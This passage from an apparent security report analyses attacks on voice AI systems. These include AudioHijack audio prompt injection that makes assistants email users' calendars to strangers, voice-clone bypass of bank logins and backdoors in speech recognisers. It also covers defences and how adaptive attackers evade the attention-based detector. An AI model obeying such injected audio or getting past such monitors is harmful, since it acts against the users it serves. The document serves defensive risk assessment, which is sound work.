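Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, tested randomized smoothing on one-second recordings of single words. The smoothed model classified about 92% of them correctly, with some guarantee. But the typical guarantee covered only perturbations at least 84 dB below the speech at the lowest noise level, and at least 66 dB below it at the highest. A perturbation 66 dB below the speech has about one two-thousandth of its amplitude. AudioHijack's perturbations, at about 30 dB below the speech, have about 60 times that amplitude.

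Park and colleagues could have used more noise, because accuracy barely fell as they increased it, but this would not have closed the gap. They used 10,000 noisy copies per recording, and even if the recogniser gives the same answer for every copy, Φ⁻¹(p) is only about 3.2 at their confidence level. Covering a perturbation at 30 dB would therefore require noise with about 1.25 times the amplitude of the speech, and a recogniser is unlikely to give the same answer 10,000 times in that much noise.

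Running a model thousands of times per recording is also slow, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the method's main weakness. The vote in the table by Liao and colleagues avoids most of this computation, but it was the least effective defence there.

Published guarantees can also look stronger than they are. On environmental sounds, smoothing the mel features gave a guarantee for 68.4% of recordings, and smoothing the waveform gave one for 65.5%. But the mel guarantee covers changes to the features, while an attacker changes the waveform, and a small change to one can be a large change to the other. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. For audio, one reason is that many attacks don't involve a small perturbation.

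### Looking for signs of a hijacked model

Because no defence had been designed for their AudioHijack attack, Chen and colleagues adapted several from text-based models. They first warned the model about injected instructions and showed it examples. For most kinds of misbehaviour, this lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points.

Another defence asked the model to check whether its own reply matched the user's request. This caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of benign recordings. If ten out of 10,000 recordings contained an attack, the check would catch about three and raise some 400 false alarms. It missed nearly all attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim to be unable to hear, since a model that wasn't under attack could give the same reply. It caught a larger share of the attacks that produced openly malicious replies.

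Hiding some of the audio tokens and measuring how much the model's predictions changed was more promising, with an area under the curve of 0.71 to 0.85. But at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it misjudged 21% to 36% of recordings.

The best detector examined the model's attention. AudioHijack works partly by drawing attention away from the user's request and towards the altered audio. The detector therefore computes

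D = W_audio − W_request

for every part of the model that assigns attention, and a simple classifier separates normal from abnormal patterns. It had a precision of 0.98, which means that 98% of its alarms were correct, and a recall of 0.93, which means that it caught 93% of attacks.

Chen and colleagues then adapted the attack by demanding less attention for the audio. The detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than ten percentage points. If half the test recordings were benign, these figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of them before the adaptation and 8% after. The detector still makes the attack harder, but an attacker who can try several recordings will probably get one through. The detector also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model through an API usually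 doesn't have.

### Requiring the user's own voice

Attention-based detection looks for a computed perturbation. When an attacker talks over the user instead, the system can check whether the recording contains a second speaker. *Piggybacking on Perception* proposes a three-step defence that does this without requiring anyone to enrol a voice beforehand. First, software separates the recording into a main voice and a possible second voice. If the second is loud enough, the software computes a speaker embedding for each and compares them. If the voices differ, a recogniser transcribes the second one to check for meaningful words. The system blocks the request only if all three checks indicate an attack.

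The defence cut the average attack success rate across the benchmark's ten disguises from 49% to 14%. The rate fell from 71% to 2% for high-frequency commands and from 72% to 29% for foreign-language commands. The digital version of DolphinAttack still succeeded 34% of the time. On Qwen3-Omni-Flash, the defence also did better than two others that only added instructions to the prompt, because such instructions can't separate voices that the model has already received as a mixture.

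The cost depends on where people use the agent. The researchers mixed ordinary requests with recorded background noise and counted how many the defence blocked:

| Place | Honest requests blocked, out of 200 | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Station | 0 | 0% |
| Street traffic | 1 | 0.5% |
| Bus | 2 | 1% |
| Park | 3 | 1.5% |
| Cafeteria | 28 | 14% |
| Meeting room | 70 | 35% |

Several people were talking at once in the meeting room, and the defence can't distinguish a colleague's remark from an attacker's command. The agent could ask the user to confirm a request instead of blocking it, but in a meeting it would do so for about one request in three.

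An attacker who speaks in a clone of the user's voice can defeat the comparison between speakers, because the two voices' embeddings lie close together and the software treats them as the same person. The defence detects an attack only if all three checks point to one, so defeating this check is enough. A recording of the user giving a suitable command would work too. The researchers acknowledge both weaknesses but didn't measure them.

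Even so, the defence changes who can attack. Someone who broadcasts a command to thousands of homes can't copy every listener's voice, but a colleague who has recorded the user can copy that user's voice. The defence also works only while the user is speaking, because otherwise there is no second voice to compare with the attacker's.

### Requiring more than sound

The attackers in this report mostly control only the system's audio input, so an operator can require **confirmation through a second channel**, such as a tap on the user's unlocked phone. The tap stops the attack even if the model has followed the attacker's instruction. A spoken "yes" is much weaker, because the attackers of the Echo added one to their recording.

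The confirmation has to show what will happen, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. The application should take these details directly from the tool call, because a hijacked model could describe the action falsely. An adaptive attacker then has to gain control of the phone or persuade the user to approve. Persuasion is a risk because users who confirm every trivial request may stop reading the details. Operators can limit this risk and the inconvenience by asking only before actions that are high-stakes or hard to undo.

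**Limited tool permissions** reduce what a successful attack can achieve. A podcast summariser doesn't need permission to send email. If an assistant needs access to both the user's calendar and email, the application can refuse to send anything to a new address while the model processes third-party audio. This would have blocked AudioHijack's attempt to send the user's appointments to a stranger. The attacker can still misuse any action the assistant may take without the user's approval, or make it give a false answer. Honest users lose some convenience, especially if they want the assistant to act on the contents of a recording.

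**Liveness challenges** require a caller to do something unpredictable, such as repeating a new sentence within a few seconds. They stop an attacker who has only an old recording. A challenge of six random digits has a million possible combinations, but an attacker with recordings of all ten digits can assemble any of them. Text-to-speech cloning can produce any sentence, and voice conversion can answer almost immediately, so against these attacks the challenge mainly tests how quickly the attacker can respond. But strict time limits exclude some honest callers, such as people who stammer or have a poor connection.

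A liveness challenge doesn't help against auditory prompt injection in a file, because the person who submits the recording is a real, honest, logged-in user who would pass the challenge.

**Rate limits** work against attackers who need many attempts at the real target. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, three attempts give the attacker a 14% chance and thirty give 79%. A daily limit also slows attacks such as Occam, but not an attacker who practises on a private copy of the model. Lockouts may let anyone who knows a customer's account number lock the customer out by failing on purpose.

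**Checking a model's origin** protects against backdoors that someone added to a copy of the model. The operator downloads the model from its developer and compares the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one the developer published. This takes little time and doesn't affect users. An attacker then has to tamper with the developer's own release or with the operator's copy after the check.

Removing a backdoor later is much less reliable. Fine-tuning Whisper on clean data largely removed the backdoor tied to a person's voice, but the one in *GhostWord* still worked 86% of the time after fine-tuning. Pruning, which disables suspicious parts of the network, cut that backdoor's success rate to 2%, but it made the model useless by raising the word error rate on ordinary speech from 15% to 59%. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) notes that nobody has proposed a dedicated defence against TrojanModel,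 another backdoor attack on speech recognisers.

### Matching defences to attackers

| Defence | What the attacker needs to get past it | Attackers it can stop | Attackers it doesn't stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison with a distorted copy | A louder perturbation | Someone who must hide a perturbation from listeners | Anyone who uses real or cloned speech, or a file that nobody plays |
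| Adversarial training or purification | The defended model's weights, or a different kind of change | Someone who reuses a perturbation made for the public model | Someone with the feature-vocoder attack, or anyone who uses ordinary speech |
| Attention-based detection | A version of the attack that draws less attention | Most users of AudioHijack who don't know about the detector | About a third of attempts by those who do; its results for spoken instructions are unknown |
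| Voice separation | A recording or clone of the user's voice | A stranger or broadcaster who talks over the user | Someone who has the user's voice, waits for silence or alters a file |
| Confirmation on another device | The device, or a user who approves without checking | Anyone who can only send sound, ultrasound or light and wants an action carried out | Someone who wants a false answer, a wrong transcript or silence |
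| Limited tool permissions | A harmful use of the remaining tools | Someone who wants an action that the agent can't perform | Someone who wants a false answer or misuses a permitted action |
| Liveness challenge | A fast voice clone | A caller with an old recording | A caller with voice conversion, or a third party who alters a file |
| Rate limit | A method that works within a few attempts, or a similar model to practise on | Someone who guesses PINs or needs thousands of queries | Someone with a good voice clone or a perturbation that transfers |
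| Check of the model's origin | Access to the developer's release or the operator's servers | Someone who distributes an altered copy | A malicious insider at the developer, or anyone who attacks through sound |

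## Reading success rates and assessing two systems

To choose between these defences, an operator has to estimate how likely each attack is to work on their own system. The operator can start with published success rates, but most cover only part of what an attacker has to achieve.

### The chain behind a success rate

The attacker's sound has to arrive in usable form, the model has to mishear it or obey it, the system has to act, and nobody may stop the action in time. The probability of all four is

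P = P(arrives) × P(misheard | arrives) × P(acts | misheard) × P(not stopped | acts),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose 80% of the sounds arrive intact, 50% of those fool the model, the system acts on 60% of the false commands, and nobody stops half of the resulting actions (all assumed). The attack then succeeds 12% of the time, but an experiment that tested only the model would give a rate of 50%.

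Chen and colleagues calculated AudioHijack's success at misusing tools in a similar way. They multiplied the share of trials in which the model called a tool, the share of those calls with valid syntax, and the share of valid calls that ran with the right tool and details. For the attack that emails the user's calendar to a stranger, the rates were:

| Model | Called the tool | Valid syntax | Ran correctly | Product |
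| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ultravox | 96% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 90% | 100% | 92% | 83% |
| Voxtral Mini | 63% | 97% | 96% | 59% |

Voxtral Mini falls behind mainly in the first column, where its requests for confirmation count as failures.

These products cover only the middle steps of the chain. The models received the sounds as files, so arrival was certain, and no real user was there to stop the email. An operator has to estimate separately how often a sound would reach the model and how often a user would fail to stop the email. The products already include the rates for the middle steps, so multiplying by those rates again would count them twice.

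Multiplying rates from separate experiments can also mislead when the same property affects both. Suppose half of an attacker's recordings are loud, and these always survive a phone line but always alert the listener. The other half are quiet, and these never survive and never alert anyone. Multiplying the 50% survival rate by the 50% rate of going unnoticed suggests a 25% chance of success, but the true chance is zero because no recording does both.

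The result is still a chance per attempt, so the expected number of successes also depends on how often someone tries. If a broadcast reached a million devices, an attack that works 0.1% of the time would succeed about a thousand times. An attack with a 12% success rate may never succeed if only one person has a reason to try it.

### What pushes a figure up or down

Before using a published rate, an operator should check how the researchers obtained it:

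| Question | Effect on the rate | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the sound reach the model as a file? | Too high for an attack through the air | A 2020 attack on speaker verification that Kamel and colleagues list worked 98% of the time as a file and 50% through the air |
| Did the researchers select recordings that already worked? | Too high for an attacker who can't test them first | Chen and colleagues sent hosted models only sounds that had worked on local copies |
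| What counted as a success? | Too high if the right words were enough | Ultravox agreed to download a file in 98% of trials but downloaded it in 86% |
| Did an AI model judge the results? | Too high or too low | Qwen-Max judged whose request the agent followed in *Piggybacking on Perception* |
| Did people listen to the sounds? | Too high if someone will be nearby and nobody tested this | AudioHijack had no listening test |
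| Does the target carry out ordinary requests? | Too low if it often fails | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite carried out 42% |
| Is the rate an average over several methods? | Too low for an attacker who can pick the best one | Gemini 3 Pro followed 69.1% of hidden commands on average, but 91.0% of those with the "pulse" distortion |
| Did the researchers adapt the attack to the target? | Too low if they didn't | Wang and colleagues used fixed amounts of distortion on every product |

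Judging errors matter most when the success rate is low. A hypothetical judge that wrongly counted 5% of failures as successes would make an attack that never worked appear to work 5% of the time. *Piggybacking on Perception* reports a 5.8% success rate for whispered commands, so if its judge made errors at that rate, the commands may hardly have worked at all.

A study can also run many trials of only a few attacks. Apart from the tool tests, Chen and colleagues ran 13,000 trials of AudioHijack, but these used only 130 different sounds, each tested with 100 user requests. The trials are good evidence that a sound can work with many requests, but weaker evidence of how often an attacker's next sound would work, because a badly made sound could fail with all 100 requests.

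The operator's settings also affect success rates. When Chen and colleagues made Voxtral Mini's word choice more random than the default, success rates fell more for attacks on tools than for other attacks, because a tool call has to follow an exact format. The other attacks still worked more than 60% of the time at the most random setting, so randomness is a poor defence against them.

### What has happened outside laboratories

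Burger King's 2017 advert is a clear example of someone deliberately making other people's devices respond. For voice logins, much of the public evidence comes from journalists who attacked their own accounts. Incident databases list these tests alongside crimes, so counting them as thefts overestimates the number of victims. OECD's *AI Deepfake Clone Successfully Bypasses Bank Security and Deceives Family* (2023) describes how Wall Street Journal columnist Joanna Stern got past her own bank's voice check with a clone. The AI Incident Database includes the Vice journalist's test at Lloyds.

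One report comes closer to describing a crime against a voice login. In its 2023 summary of a New York Times article, The Trusted Professional reported that a customer of Nuance, a voice authentication vendor, had been "the victim of a deepfake attack" in late 2022. That could mean a fake voice passed the login or fooled an employee. Reality Defender's *How a Global Bank Defends Contact Centers Against Deepfake Threats* describes a rise in fake calls that got past a bank's voice biometrics. But Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, and it doesn't name the bank, so outsiders can't check the claim.

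Fraud against people is much better documented. Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* describes how the chairman of the private bank Fideuram received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the head of its parent company. The chairman then received a call in the cloned voice of a lawyer and had staff transfer €95 million. Authorities have recovered about €53 million. According to Biometric Update's *35m stolen in voice clone as deepfake tech availability increases*, court documents revealed that a banker transferred $35 million to criminals who imitated a company director. *US Banks Sued After Artificial Intelligence Sparks $20,000 Fraudulent Transfer* (Emem, 2025) reports on a lawsuit by a Texas man whose accountant sent $20,000 after hearing a clone of the man's voice.

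In all three cases, the cloned voice persuaded a person. These cases show that criminals have voice-cloning tools and a motive to use them, but not how often a speaker verification system would accept the same voices.

Some "voice attacks" may not involve a synthetic voice. *How AI is enabling voice-based hacking attacks to become riskier* (Randall, 2026) describes calls to employees of hedge funds and other financial firms. According to Biometric Update's *Wall Street vishing attacks expose voice as a weak link*, Google's account of the campaign focuses on callers who posed as the help desk and sent employees to fake login pages. Google didn't say that investigators had confirmed any cloned voices. Randall also cites a survey by the security company Mutare that groups AI voice attacks with caller ID spoofing and spam calls, so a bank can't use the survey's total to estimate attacks on its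 login.

A lack of reported attacks is hard to interpret. Lloyds said in 2023 that it had not seen a synthetic voice used to defraud one of its customers. That is some evidence against frequent, obvious attacks at the time. But a cloned voice that passes the login appears in the bank's records as the customer, and when the customer complains, the bank may blame a stolen password. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence zfalšuje hlas bankovního poradce k nerozeznání* notes that Czech police usually don't specify whether a fraudulent caller used a cloned voice.

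If investigators recognised a clone in one out of five successful attacks (an assumed rate), their chance of missing every clone would be 33% after five attacks (0.8⁵) but only 1% after twenty. So if a bank investigates its losses and reports no clones, a wave of successful attacks is unlikely, but there may have been a handful. The lack of reports also doesn't show that the login is strong, because criminals may find it easier to deceive employees. For voice agents, a lack of reports is even weaker evidence that attacks are rare, because an email sent by a hijacked assistant looks like one the user requested, and many of these products are new.

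### A bank's phone login

In one example, a bank identifies callers by voice and runs an anti-spoofing detector on each call. The attacker is a stranger who has found recordings of a customer.

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| What does the attacker want? | A false identity, then account details or a payment |
| Who is the attacker? | A caller who pretends to be the customer |
| Where does the sound enter? | A phone call |
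| What does the attacker know? | What the login asks for, the customer's personal details and about 20 minutes of the customer's speech |
| How many attempts are possible? | Unlimited versions in private and three calls before a lockout (assumed) |
| Who must not notice? | The detector and the bank's staff, and the customer until the money has gone |
| What does it cost? | Minutes to hours of computing per voice |

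In Hong and colleagues' experiments, 56.2% of clones made with GPT-SoVITS passed the speaker check, and the detector missed 24.8% of fakes from unfamiliar synthesisers. If the two checks fail independently, a clone passes both 14% of the time (0.562 × 0.248). The table shows how this rate changes under other conditions. Each row changes only one condition unless stated otherwise.

| Condition | Calculation | Chance of success |
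| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt, independent checks | 0.562 × 0.248 | 14% |
| Every fake that the detector misses also matches the voice | 0.248 | 25% |
| The detector has trained on the attacker's synthesiser | 0.562 × 0.0083 | 0.5% |
| Three independent attempts (assumed) | 1 − 0.86³ | 36% |
| A phone line changes the rates to 45% and 40% (both assumed) | 0.45 × 0.40 | 18% |
| The bank also asks for a date of birth, which the attacker knows 80% of the time (assumed) | 0.14 × 0.80 | 11% |
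| The bank also requires the customer's phone, which the attacker controls 2% of the time (assumed) | 0.14 × 0.02 | 0.3% |

Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024) explain in *a-DCF* that a standard measure for combined systems also assumes that the two checks fail independently, which lets researchers develop the speaker check and the detector separately, even on different data. But a better clone may do well on both checks. Hong and colleagues found that many of the fakes their detector missed came from high-fidelity synthesisers that produced natural rhythm and breathing. An attacker can also compute a perturbation that targets both checks at once. If the two checks instead tended to fail on different clones, the chance of a clone passing both would be below 14%, and with these rates it could be as low as zero.

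The 14% also combines results for different synthesisers. The 56.2% is for GPT-SoVITS, whose speech the detector had trained on. The detector's equal error rate on familiar synthesisers was 0.83%, which gives the 0.5% in the table. The 24.8% comes from eight other synthesisers, and Hong and colleagues didn't report how often clones from those eight passed the speaker check. If a new synthesiser's clones passed it as often as Bert-VITS2's did (82.7%), the chance of passing both the speaker check and the detector would be 21%. The 24.8% is based on only 169 fakes, and sampling error alone would allow anything from about 18% to 31%.

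The bank's speaker check may be stronger than the one in the experiment. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested cloned voices on an open model of the same design, and every cloning method got past it. Clones from the quicker methods never activated Siri or Bixby, and at least half of those from the best method failed. This is weak evidence about a bank that accepts any speech, because those assistants check a fixed phrase and because cloning has improved since.

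**Repeated attempts** raise the chance of success from 14% to 36% over three tries only if each attempt is independent. If 14% of customers have voices that always clone well and the rest never do, three attempts are no better than one. The journalist's test at Lloyds falls between these cases, because it failed several times and then worked after changes to the clone. An attacker can also try many customers once each. With 50 victims at 14% each, about seven attempts would succeed, and a limit on failures per account would not stop them.

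**Phone bandwidth** could change the result in either direction. A phone line removes high frequencies that may help the speaker check recognise the customer, but it can also remove traces that would reveal the clone. Hong and colleagues tested neither effect. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) describes attacks that fooled detectors in a phone conversation setting without access to the detectors' internals, so the bank shouldn't rely on the line for protection. It can measure both rates by playing clones of its own staff through real calls.

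**A second factor** helps only if the attacker is unlikely to have it already. The NZ Herald reports that hackers sell stolen customer data that helps with this kind of fraud, so a date of birth adds little protection. Control of the customer's phone adds much more. But the 2% figure doesn't apply to a thief who stole the phone unlocked or a relative who can pick it up, so those attackers need a separate profile.

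The detector has a cost as well. Its 24.8% is an equal error rate, so at that threshold it also rejects about a quarter of genuine callers. Shim and colleagues propose weighing both kinds of mistake by how often they occur and how much they cost. Leaving out strangers who use their own voices, the average cost per call is

C_refuse · π_customer · P_refuse + C_fraud · π_clone · P_accept,

where each C is the cost of one mistake, each π the share of calls from that group and each P the error rate. Assume that sending a genuine caller to a member of staff costs $5 and a successful clone costs $5,000. The detector cuts the chance of success from 56% to 14%, which saves about $2,100 per cloned call. It also adds about $1.24 to the cost of every genuine call. It therefore pays for itself only if at least one call in 1,700 or so uses a clone. With fewer clones, the bank should choose a less strict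 threshold, find a better detector or spend the money on the second factor.

### A meeting assistant with email and calendar access

The second system is an audio language model that listens to online meetings, takes spoken requests from the host, and can read the host's calendar and send email. One participant wants the model to email the calendar to an outside address. This participant could either have the model's weights and use AudioHijack, or lack the weights and talk over the host in a foreign language.

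| Question | Participant with the weights | Participant without the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does the attacker want? | The host's calendar | The host's calendar |
| Who is the attacker? | An invited third party, with the host present | The same |
| Where does the sound enter? | The participant's own audio on the call | The same, while the host is talking to the assistant |
| What does the attacker know? | The model or one with the same audio encoder, and its tools | Roughly which tools the assistant has |
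| How many attempts are possible? | Unlimited rehearsals, then one or two per meeting (assumed) | Rehearsals on the same product, then one or two per meeting (assumed) |
| Who must not notice? | The host and other participants, who may hear a slight echo | The same people, who may hear a foreign voice |
| What does it cost? | About $2 to $7 of computing per sound at the price assumed earlier | Synthetic speech |

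No experiment covers either attack from start to finish, so the estimate has to combine measured and assumed rates:

| Step | With the weights | Without the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sound survives the call | 50% (assumed) | 90% (assumed) |
| The model obeys and uses its tools | 59% (Voxtral Mini, from files) | 72% (average of 11 models, from digital mixtures) |
| The attack still works in a long recording | 60% (from a test on another model) | 100% (assumed, because the command is live) |
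| Nobody stops the email in time | 90% (assumed) | 30% (assumed) |
| All steps | 16% | 19% |

The difference between 16% and 19% isn't meaningful, because if the AudioHijack sound survived 70% of calls instead of 50%, its total would rise to 22% and the order would reverse. Comparing where each attacker tends to fail is more useful. AudioHijack may not survive the call and its effect may fade in a long recording, but few people would notice it. The foreign-language command reaches the model easily, but other people hear it too. Having the model's weights therefore mainly makes the attack harder to notice. Alert participants are a defence only against the attacker without the weights, and only if they react before the assistant sends the email.

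The second column also depends on the assistant ignoring requests from other participants. If it takes requests from anyone, the attacker can simply ask for the calendar while the host is out of the room.

Requiring the host to approve each email on a phone protects against both attackers. If the host approves 5% of malicious emails (assumed), the attackers' chances of success fall from 16% and 19% to 0.8% and 1.0%. If the host has stopped reading the prompts and approves 30% (assumed), the chances fall only to about 5% and 6%.

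The voice-separation defence from *Piggybacking on Perception* could make the host careless about alarms, because nearly all of them would be false. It wrongly blocked 35% of ordinary requests in meeting-room noise. If the host makes 20 spoken requests a day (assumed), and the assistant asks for confirmation instead of blocking, the host would get seven false alarms a day, or 1,750 in a year of 250 working days (assumed). With one attack a month (assumed), at most 12 alarms a year would be real, fewer than one in a hundred.

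Voice separation lowers the success rate of foreign-language commands from 72% to 29%. With the other assumptions unchanged, the total for the participant without the weights falls from 19% to 8%. But if the constant false alarms also raise the share of malicious emails that the host approves from 5% to 30%, the extra defence makes the system less secure, because the attack succeeds 2.3% of the time, compared with 1.0% with email confirmation alone.

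If we assume that two of the host's 20 requests involve sending email, confirming only those reduces the number of prompts from seven a day to two. Each prompt shows a recipient that the host can check. The prompts also cover AudioHijack, which voice separation isn't designed to detect because the attack adds no second voice.

The false alarms come from mixed audio. If the meeting software gives the assistant each participant's audio separately, the assistant can take requests only from the host's microphone and has no mixture to separate. That would stop participants from giving it requests by talking over the host through the call, but not AudioHijack, because the assistant still has to process the other participants' audio to summarise what they said.
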